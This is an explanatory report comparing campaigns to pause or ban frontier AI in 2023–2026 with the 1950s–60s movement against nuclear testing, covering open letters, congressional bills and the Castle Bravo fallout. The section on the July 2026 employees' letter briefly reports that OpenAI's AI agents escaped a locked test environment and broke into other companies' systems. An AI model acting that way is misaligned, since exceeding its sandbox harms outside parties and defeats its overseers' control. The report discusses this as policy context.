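# Calls to halt AI development compared with the campaigns against nuclear weapons testing

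## What is being compared, and who makes the comparison?

The campaign against nuclear weapons testing was an international protest movement of the 1950s and early 1960s. Scientists, pacifists, clergy and worried parents pressed the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons. In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and legislators have called on companies and governments to halt the development of AI systems more capable than existing ones. Some have asked for a pause of a few months and others for a permanent halt.

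Supporters and opponents of the campaign to halt AI development both compare it with the movements against nuclear weapons. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* (September 2026) recommends the American antinuclear campaign of the 1980s as a model. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called that campaign "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Neither article uses the campaign that preceded the 1963 test ban treaty as its model, so it matters which campaign a writer means by "the antinuclear movement".

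### Nuclear tests and training runs

A nuclear test is a trial explosion that a state sets off to learn whether a design works and how powerful it is. Fallout is the radioactive material that the explosion throws into the air and that later settles on land, water and food. Some of it lands near the site within hours, but the finest particles can stay in the air for months or years and settle on the other side of the world. On 1 March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, dropped fallout on inhabited islands and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. This gave people who had thought of the bomb as a wartime danger a reason to debate its dangers in peacetime too.

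Campaigners against AI development most often want to stop the training run, the computation that produces an AI model from data. The model starts as a huge set of numbers, which computers repeatedly adjust to reduce the model's errors on the data. Compute is the amount of calculation a training run uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. An AI pause is a temporary halt to training models above a stated level of compute or capability.

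A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, instead follows a definition based on danger, under which frontier AI means highly capable models that could pose a severe risk to public safety. A model can meet the second definition after it stops meeting the first, because the arrival of a better model doesn't make it less dangerous.

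The comparison matches a nuclear test with an AI training run, since each is a large, deliberate step that a ban can specify. A state can own a bomb whose design it has never tested, as the United States did with the one it dropped on Hiroshima, so a ban on tests mostly slowed the improvement of nuclear weapons. But a frontier model does not exist until somebody completes a training run, so a ban on training would stop developers from producing new ones.

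### What the campaigners wanted

In *How to Save the World*, Meyer describes protest against nuclear weapons as coming in waves. Scientists who had helped to build the bomb led the first wave after 1945. Later waves opposed nuclear tests, antiballistic missiles and, in the 1980s, the arms race as a whole. People within a single wave also wanted different things. Meyer notes that some opponents of antiballistic missiles hoped to preserve the deterrent value of offensive weapons, while others saw their opposition as a first step towards ending the arms race. He asks which demands should be used to judge such a movement's success. The answer matters for the comparison with AI because the nuclear demands had different outcomes.

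Campaigners against nuclear testing wanted the nuclear powers to give up one activity. Their full demand was a comprehensive test ban, which would prohibit all nuclear test explosions, including underground ones. It would not remove any weapons from existing arsenals. The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), an American group founded in 1957, worked for the ban mainly through ordinary politics.

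Unilateral disarmament means that one state gives up its nuclear weapons whatever others do. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), which began in Britain in 1958, became the best-known advocate of it, although its members also opposed nuclear tests. A government that disarms this way bears the whole burden itself, with no promise from its rivals.

The nuclear freeze was a 1980s proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, set it out in a four-page call in 1980. According to The Nation, she thought the public disliked both one-sided measures and technical quarrels over individual weapons, and she stressed that her plan would leave the two superpowers at parity. The freeze's central feature was that it applied to both sides, so it was not a form of unilateral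 disarmament. It went much further than a test ban, but it would have let each side keep every weapon it already had.

AI campaigners have adopted the word "freeze", though not always the demand that both sides stop. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on people to walk out on 20 October 2026 under the slogan "Freeze AI Now", with partners that included a nurses' union, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the consumer organisation Public Citizen. In November Public Citizen and three other plaintiffs sued Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI company. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), they want a Californian court to forbid the five companies to develop or deploy anything more capable than their own best current model. Such an order would not bind a laboratory in China. Because it is one-sided, the demand is closer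 to CND's demand on Britain than to Forsberg's proposal, though it is not a demand for disarmament, since the companies would keep the models they have.

Two days after the suit, protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices made a demand much closer to hers. They wanted the United States and China to negotiate a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI that would exceed human ability in essentially all cognitive work. enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*, a Greek report that draws on the news agency AFP, put the crowd at about 150.

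The table compares the main dates. A moratorium (third row) is a halt that each party declares for itself, without a treaty, and can end at will.

| Date | Event | Demand at issue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 1954 | An American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll spreads fallout over inhabited islands and a fishing boat | End to tests |
| 1957–1958 | Campaigners found SANE in the United States and CND in Britain | End to tests; for CND also unilateral disarmament |
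| November 1958 to September 1961 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observe a moratorium, until the Soviet Union resumes testing | End to tests |
| 5 August 1963 | The three governments sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty | End to tests, except underground |
| 1980–1982 | Forsberg publishes her call; about a million people rally in New York in June 1982 | Nuclear freeze |
| September 1996 | The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opens for signature; it has not entered into force | End to all tests |
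| March 2023 | An open letter asks AI laboratories to stop their largest training runs for six months | AI pause |
| October 2025 | More than 700 public figures and researchers sign the Statement on Superintelligence | Ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe |
| 21 March 2026 | Protesters gather outside AI companies in San Francisco | AI pause |
| 23 September 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar present a bill in Congress | AI pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence |
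| 12 November 2026 | Public Citizen and three other plaintiffs sue five American companies | Halt by court order |
| 14 November 2026 | Protesters in San Francisco call for a treaty between the United States and China | Ban on superintelligence by treaty |

The March 2023 letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. *Pause Advocacy*, an unsigned wiki page, reports that the letter drew more than 30,000 signatures and that the laboratories ignored it. PauseAI, an international campaign group, was founded the same year. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a march past AI companies' London offices in February 2026, which PauseAI organised with a new British group, Pull the Plug. Some marchers feared human extinction. Others objected to harm that AI is already doing to jobs or the arts, and the organisers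 presented this mixture as a strength. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls the San Francisco protest of March 2026 the largest AI safety protest in American history, but expresses more doubt that people who disagree about the danger will stay united.

Crowds at AI protests are still tiny. About 300 people attended the London march at its peak, compared with a million at the 1982 nuclear freeze rally in New York. The AI movement's youth doesn't easily explain the gap, since the New York rally came only a little over two years after Forsberg published her call. Public opinion doesn't obviously explain it either. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* cites surveys in which almost 70% of respondents support a pause, and polls in the 1980s found 70% or more for a bilateral freeze. PauseAI is an interested party, and agreeing with a pollster takes little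 effort, but on these numbers the AI campaign has public support and lacks people who will turn out.

### Technologies, institutions and movements

Someone who compares AI with nuclear weapons may be comparing the two technologies, the institutions that govern them, or the movements that oppose them. Evidence that supports one of these comparisons often doesn't support the others.

PauseAI compares technologies when it proposes that governments track GPUs, the chips that carry out training runs, as they track the materials for nuclear weapons. Sanders and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare institutions. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, Sanders told reporters that he had modelled his bill's penalties on the laws against unlawful development of nuclear weapons. The Institute, which expects superintelligence to kill everyone, modelled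 its draft agreement of May 2026 on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. This report compares movements, looking at what campaigners demanded, whom they persuaded, and what governments did next. It covers the other two comparisons where they affect this one. For example, whether inspectors could check an AI halt depends on what chips and models are like.

Campaigners also cite precedents other than nuclear weapons. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* bases its case for a treaty on the bans of blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

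Most published objections to the comparison concern the technologies. In *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) grant an important similarity, which is that both technologies need scarce physical inputs, enriched uranium or plutonium for nuclear weapons and advanced chips for AI. But they argue that the two otherwise differ. A power reactor can run without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessed plutonium, so inspectors can monitor the line between peaceful and military work. AI has no such line, since a system that helps chemists design a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Reactors and centrifuges are hard to move across a border unseen, whereas anyone can copy an openly released model and cheaply remove its safeguards by further training. Governments also do not hold the technology; in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine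 learning models and governments built two.

Klyman and Piliero conclude that states should mostly give up trying to restrict AI and agree on rules of conduct instead. Their precedents include the American–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which each navy warns the other of dangerous manoeuvres. States could give similar warnings before large training runs.

These points are a weaker case against a pause than they seem. Those about copying and about drugs and neurotoxins concern models that already exist, while a pause would apply to making the next one. Klyman and Piliero themselves say that governments can control compute at that stage, because few countries make the chips. The figure of 51 also covers "notable" models, a wider class than frontier models, and the plaintiffs in San Francisco needed only five defendants to sue the leading American developers.

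Another of their points does apply to the comparison of movements. They write that nuclear governance was a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. But the 1963 treaty came eighteen years after Hiroshima, and Meyer counts fallout from tests among the newly recognised dangers that led people to protest. Some kind of shock may have been necessary, but it didn't have to be the destruction of a city.

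A commenter on *Efficacy of AI activism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that AI activism differs from earlier campaigns, which never faced companies willing to spend perhaps tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or technologies that policymakers saw as uniquely important to national competitiveness. The difference in lobbying money is real. The point about competitiveness may hold for genetically modified crops, but it is hard to apply to nuclear weapons, which both superpowers treated as vital.

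### What scholars have compared so far

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works from the academic side of the debate. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, scanned titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She included works that dealt mainly with the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She excluded those that used the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued for extending existing law to particular applications such as AI-enabled weapons.

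Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology fall into four areas. The first is the early history of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission to the failed American plan of 1946 for international control. The second is strategy between rival powers, including deterrence. The third is the use of nuclear agreements and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models for international bodies. The fourth is the use of nuclear power regulation as a model for domestic safety rules.

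Hatz finds the same cautions across much of this literature. AI is software and hard to monitor, it changes fast, private companies lead it, and there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Most of the scholars she reviews also decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many uses besides weapons, but Klyman and Piliero list arms races among the similarities. She thinks the analogy can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it supplies concepts, helps identify what will not work, and makes it possible to discuss radical proposals.

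None of the four areas is about public campaigns. The closest is Grace's study of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who tried to keep fission research secret and alert officials before the bomb existed. Grace judged his success limited or ambiguous, and he was trying to persuade colleagues and governments rather than the public. The search itself may explain part of the gap. The nuclear keywords that Hatz gives as examples include "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace", but none refers to protest, disarmament or test bans. The gap is still striking, because the literature is large and campaigners and columnists readily make the comparison.

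In an earlier comparison, from 2018, Levornik sought lessons from the antinuclear movement for the campaign against autonomous weapons, which can select and kill targets by themselves. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) dates the launch of that campaign, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, to early 2013. By the end of that year, the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN forum that had already dealt with landmines and blinding lasers, had agreed to take up the subject. Lessons from that campaign may not carry over to calls to halt frontier training runs, because it opposed a kind of weapon, while a halt would require companies to forgo a product with a vast civilian market.

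### When a precedent counts

A past result supports an expectation about AI only if the conditions that produced it are present again. The 1963 treaty is not evidence that a partial ban on AI is achievable until someone has identified what made the treaty possible and found the same conditions today. Similarly, the superpowers' failure to sign a nuclear freeze does not show that an AI freeze must fail. If a condition is missing, the precedent no longer supports the expectation, but governments might still reach the goal another way.

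The conditions are hard to identify. Hatz repeats two warnings from the works she reviewed, that history offers no direct counterfactuals and that a single case is weak evidence for a general rule. Meyer adds that officials rarely credit protesters with changing their minds, so memoirs and interviews are poor evidence of influence. But he finds that shifts in politics and policy explain more about when protest grows than tactics and slogans do. Large movements usually form when experts and officials disagree among themselves and the losing side appeals to the public.

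That condition seems to hold for AI in late 2026. On 23 September the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and asked for global safety rules, one day after President Trump told the General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. If Meyer is right, the protests should therefore grow. Their growth would not be enough to produce a treaty, which also needs governments that want one. When Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on 19 November, the two promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but they announced no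 major breakthrough.

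## What do the calls to halt AI ask for?

The main demands of people who want to halt AI development are in three open letters and two bills in Congress, dating from March 2023 to September 2026. Few of these people began by asking for a treaty. The signatories of the first letter asked companies to stop voluntarily for six months, while the latest bill would stop them by law and permanently ban superintelligence.

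### The six-month pause of 2023

The first letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, appeared in March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly.

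The threshold was the capability of a product, GPT-4, rather than a number. A laboratory learns how capable a model is by training and testing it, so a company that wanted to comply would have had to predict each model's capability before training it. The cautious choice would have been to cancel any training run about as large as GPT-4's.

The signatories made much of their case by asking whether companies should flood the public with propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs, build minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation. They added that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from the Quebec institute that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, quotes their complaint that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race". Part of the argument was about who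 gets to decide, so a reader could accept much of it without expecting a catastrophe.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the time Fortune (2023) reported it on 29 March. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the best known, and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed. Bengio and fellow computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the letter scientific credibility. Some early signatures were false. The Future of Life Institute (2023) explained two days later that people had maliciously added names after the letter leaked, and it vouched for the names at the top of the list. It also conceded that not all signatories agreed with the whole text.

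The laboratories ignored the letter, and Musk now leads his own AI company, xAI. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, Anthropic made a narrower promise in 2023 to pause if its technology outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta made similar commitments in 2025.

According to an opinion piece in Deseret News (2026), earlier calls to slow AI haven't made "the slightest difference". That is hard to dispute if the measure is the models that laboratories trained. But the 2023 letter did influence politics. Sanders cited its demand as evidence in the findings of his U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

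Some of the letter's harshest critics also wanted to restrain the companies. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other AI ethics researchers objected that it drew attention towards hypothetical future minds and away from harm that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of data-labelling workers and the spread of synthetic text and images. They wanted transparency and accountability for the systems already in use. They were plainly right about the remedy, because a pause on training stronger models would have left GPT-4 and older models in use, and so would not have addressed the harms they listed even if it had succeeded completely.

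Defenders of the letter can reply that its questions about propaganda and jobs come before the one about losing control. A pause also would not have kept any legislature from regulating existing products. It is harder to settle whether the letter drew attention away from present harms. At least one proposal, Sanders's data-centre bill, combines the two concerns, since its halt would last until Congress had also dealt with lost jobs, civil rights and electricity bills.

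### A ban until scientists and the public agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public firmly supports building it. The reasons it gives include economic displacement, the loss of freedom and control, risks to national security, and possible human extinction.

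This demand prohibits less than the one of 2023, but it has no time limit. Companies could still train new models that fall short of superintelligence, and the Institute's announcement praises AI tools that help people solve problems. The 2023 letter would have let a laboratory resume after six months without proving anything, whereas the Statement would require the people who want to build superintelligence to persuade scientists and the public first.

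The signatories did not say who would impose the ban, who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how public support would be measured. Someone who believes superintelligence can never be safe can read the Statement as a permanent ban, while an optimist can read it as a delay of a few years. This vagueness probably helped attract a wide range of people. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories by November 2025, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from left and right. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the AI blogger thezvi, reports that the Institute's own polling found 64% of respondents in agreement and 5% in favour of the status quo. The second condition would presumably need different polls, asking whether people want superintelligence built once scientists think it safe.

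### The employees' letter of July 2026

"Pacing the Frontier", signed on 28 July 2026, is a letter from people who work for the companies that a halt would stop. It asks the US government to back work with other countries on technical and regulatory means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It does not ask for a halt. The letter opens by saying that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, so that AI systems would do the work of producing better AI systems. It also says that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, in a sentence Reece (2026) quotes on his blog.

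The letter had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, in a copy of the list saved on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The programmer Willison noted that the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Both companies endorsed the letter.

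A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach shook Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who then said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI employee, said he had signed because he feared that no nation would win an international race.

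Some of these signatories have the authority to slow their own companies, yet they petitioned Washington, probably because of competition. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and a tool that could slow every company would remove that disadvantage. A less generous possible explanation is that signing required very little of the companies, because nothing has to stop until the tools exist and somebody decides to use them.

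The federal government was already restricting some products. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model because of officials' concerns. These measures affected release, while the employees were writing about the pace of development. Fortune adds that some experts favour an agreement like those on nuclear arms, with verification and limits on both sides.

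### Two bills in Congress

Sanders introduced the data-centre bill, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June. LegiScan's page on the House bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), showed it still in committee at the end of August.

The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run models. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers, even without proof that the owner uses it for AI. The Secretary of Energy could demand documents and carry out inspections to check compliance.

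Under the bill, companies could go on training models in the data centres they already have. The limit would affect them only as their demand for compute outgrew those buildings. Despite the bill's title, the halt is not a moratorium like the one the nuclear powers observed from 1958, because each of them could resume testing when it chose, whereas a company would have to wait for Congress to act.

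Congress could end the halt only by passing laws that meet many conditions and expressly lift it. Under those laws, the government would have to review and approve AI products before release, and workers would have to share in the gains from AI. New data centres could not raise anyone's electricity bill, worsen climate change or take public subsidies, and affected communities would have the power to refuse them. Several of these conditions have nothing to do with frontier models, but they match what many voters seem to care about. Landes's news commentary *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in the November 2026 elections, including about 33 restrictive ones that passed. It attributes the votes mainly to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

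The halt on construction would apply only in the United States, but the bill would also put pressure on other countries. It would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training at scale, to any country without comparable laws. The United States had no similar leverage over the Soviet Union in the 1950s, because the Soviets did not depend on American supplies for their bombs.

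The second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is closer to what the letter-writers wanted. It combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026, and he and Casar introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

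The pause would apply to work on systems whose training takes 10^25 operations or more. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A count of operations is a more workable threshold than "more powerful than GPT-4", because a company can calculate it before training begins. But a pause that depends on staffing a department has no predictable end. A president who disliked the rules could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them with people who would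 write weak rules.

The definition of superintelligence changed in the three weeks between the bill's announcement and its introduction. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September, according to the sponsors' release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also ban any system capable of disempowering humanity. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a human. If he was right, the first definition could have banned Astra because it included the word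 "match".

Companies that broke the law would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says these terms would apply to company decision-makers and unaffiliated people who violate the law recklessly.

The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without such an agreement. Even some who share his fears prefer other measures. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable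 deal. Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. Landes reports that the superintelligence bill (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) was in committee in both chambers after the November elections. He also reports that Democrats won both chambers in those elections, which improves the sponsors' chances of a hearing. But all pending bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. They would then need a united party, enough votes to get past the Senate's procedural hurdles, and the president's signature. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the president told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

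### The demands beside their nuclear counterparts

The table treats the pause and the ban in the Sanders–Casar bill as separate demands, because they have different nuclear counterparts.

| Demand | What stops | For how long | Who must agree | What ends the halt | Closest nuclear demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All key laboratories, or else governments | The passing of time | The test moratorium of 1958–1961 |
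| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Development of superintelligence | No fixed term | Not stated | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | The 1949 advice not to develop the hydrogen bomb |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | Nothing yet | Not applicable | The US government and foreign partners | Not applicable | The 1958 experts' talks on how to detect tests |
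| Data-centre bill (March 2026) | Building and upgrading of AI data centres | No fixed term | Congress and the president | New laws that meet the bill's conditions and expressly lift the halt | A halt to making bomb material, by one country |
| Sanders–Casar bill, pause (September 2026) | Work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | No fixed term | Congress and the president | A fully staffed department with rules in place | A halt to tests, by one country |
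| Sanders–Casar bill, ban (September 2026) | Superintelligence | Permanently | Congress and the president, then other states by agreement | Only a new law | The 1949 advice, with a pledge from other nations |

None of the six matches the nuclear freeze as a whole. The data-centre bill is closest to the part of the freeze that dealt with production, but Forsberg's proposal applied to both superpowers, while the bill's halt would begin in one country. "Pacing the Frontier" has a modest counterpart in the summer of 1958, when scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how a control system could detect nuclear tests. Their governments had not yet agreed to ban any.

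### Was the 2023 pause a moratorium?

The six-month pause proposed in 2023 and the moratorium of 1958 are both voluntary halts to an activity that improves the technology, and both let the parties keep what they have already built. The 2023 signatories also used the word "moratorium", but for the halt they wanted governments to impose if the laboratories failed to act.

In 1958, however, three governments stopped their own tests while their diplomats were negotiating a permanent ban, and each could order its weapons laboratories to comply. The 2023 letter was a petition to an open-ended list of competing companies, with no negotiation under way and no named government ready to step in. It was therefore more like the appeals that scientists and campaigners made before 1958 than like the halt itself. The companies didn't stop in response, but that is little evidence of how long an AI moratorium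 would hold if governments declared one.

A breach was also easier to define in 1958, because it meant a nuclear explosion, though a small one underground can be hard to detect. By contrast, two laboratories could have disagreed in good faith about whether a planned model would be more powerful than GPT-4.

### Banning something that nobody has built

The nuclear powers had been exploding bombs for eighteen years when the 1963 test ban prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. A ban on superintelligence would prohibit something that doesn't yet exist. In Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, a clip from a television interview, Representative Casar likens the agreements he wants to those of the Cold War, but most of those limited weapons that both sides already had or activities that both already carried out.

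The argument over the hydrogen bomb before anyone had built one is a better match. In October 1949, the scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended that the United States not develop the bomb. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other nations to pledge not to develop it either. President Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950, and the first full-scale test followed in November 1952. The advisers worked in secret, so the episode is poor evidence of what a public campaign can do. But it shows that a government can reject such advice when it expects its rival to go ahead, and Trump now talks about superintelligence in those terms.

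An advantage of banning superintelligence before it exists is that nobody has to give up a weapon or a product, although companies that have already invested hundreds of billions of dollars in trying to build it would still face a loss. The more serious, practical difficulty is that inspectors, who can look for a nuclear explosion, have no superintelligence to look for until a company has trained it, and by then the ban has failed. To work, the ban has to cover something that inspectors can observe earlier.

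The Sanders–Casar bill has two such substitutes. One is the pause above 10^25 operations, which restricts an activity, as the test ban did. The other is a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Roll Call describes systems with these characteristics as banned, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. If such systems are banned, the bill may well cover models that companies already run. According to Tom's Guide, the new department could order dangerous systems taken offline, altered or made inoperative. Giving up a working system goes further than any test ban did and is comparable to nuclear disarmament.

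## Why did fallout turn nuclear tests into a public issue, and does AI have an equivalent?

Campaigners against nuclear testing in the 1950s could point to radioactive material in fish, in milk and eventually in children's teeth. They didn't need to convince anyone that a nuclear war was coming, because the tests had already put the material there. Campaigners against frontier AI may have similar evidence, depending on which of AI's harms they focus on.

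### Castle Bravo

The American test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, known as Castle Bravo, went wrong partly because the bomb was much more powerful than its designers had expected. They had predicted 6 megatons, the equivalent of 6 million tons of TNT. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) gives the actual yield as 15 megatons, a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The explosion, on a coral reef, vaporised some ten million tons of sand, coral and water, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70*, and the debris formed a fallout cloud 100 miles wide.

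On Rongelap Atoll, about 110 miles away, the fallout looked like snow. Children played with the flakes while others kept working outdoors (Pierce, 2024, *It's The 70th Anniversary Of The Castle Bravo Nuclear Test*). American forces did not evacuate the islanders until two days later. On land, 239 Marshallese and 28 American servicemen received significant exposure, according to *The Bravo Accident*.

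Officials blamed an unexpected shift in the wind, but the National Security Archive cites a later government study that attributes the nearby fallout to the volcano-like force of the explosion. The night before the test, forecasters downgraded the weather outlook to unfavourable, and the task force moved its ships 50 miles further out but left the islanders where they were.

The public learned of the accident through the Lucky Dragon No. 5, a Japanese tuna boat with 23 men aboard. It was about 160 kilometres east of the explosion when ash began to fall on the deck. The crew had received no warning. The Atomic Heritage Foundation places the boat inside the American security zone, but the National Security Archive puts it 14 miles outside. The men soon felt sick, developed blisters after three days and lost hair after a week. A medical case report, *Management Considerations for Tooth Extraction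 in a 70-Year-Old Survivor*, gives their doses as 1.7 to 6.9 gray, a unit of absorbed radiation. Without treatment, about 4 gray kills half of the people who receive it.

Twenty-two of the men recovered enough to leave hospital. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. The case report attributes his death to multiple organ failure, while the National Security Archive describes a liver illness that radiation may have aggravated.

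American officials then made the affair worse. Their specialists refused, for security reasons, to tell the crew's doctors what the ash contained. The embassy asked whether the fishermen had communist connections, and the Japanese Foreign Ministry found none. When a cannery on the American west coast found three radioactive tuna from Japan, the State Department decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million in compensation.

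The Marshallese had less influence. On 20 April 1954 their representatives asked the United Nations to stop the tests in their islands or, failing that, to secure precautions and compensation. American officials called the suggestions "eminently reasonable", but the United States kept testing there until 1958. *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing* (Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues, 2007) reports that screening between 1993 and 1997 found 30 thyroid cancers among 3,709 Marshallese born before Castle Bravo. The US National Cancer Institute has estimated that fallout may account for up to 1.6% of all cancers among Marshallese alive between 1948 and 1970. Its estimate for the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae is 55%.

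In Japan, where people ate fish every day, the contaminated catches caused a panic. Women in Suginami, a district of Tokyo, began collecting signatures against nuclear weapons in the spring of 1954, and civic groups across the country joined them. By August 1955, about 30 million of Japan's roughly 90 million people had signed.

### The petitions and the new groups

Castle Bravo had no comparable effect in the United States or Britain, where the large protest organisations appeared only three or four years later. By then people were worried about the fallout that every large test was spreading around the world, rather than about one accident.

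Albert Schweitzer, a doctor who ran a hospital in Gabon and had won the Nobel Peace Prize, did much to spread that worry. In April 1957 Radio Oslo broadcast his "Declaration of Conscience", which described how radioactive material enters the body and might harm later generations. He asked the public to demand an end to the tests. Willard Libby, a chemist on the Atomic Energy Commission, the American agency that built and tested the bombs, answered him within days. Libby conceded that there was some risk but called it extremely small compared with the risks people accept in ordinary life.

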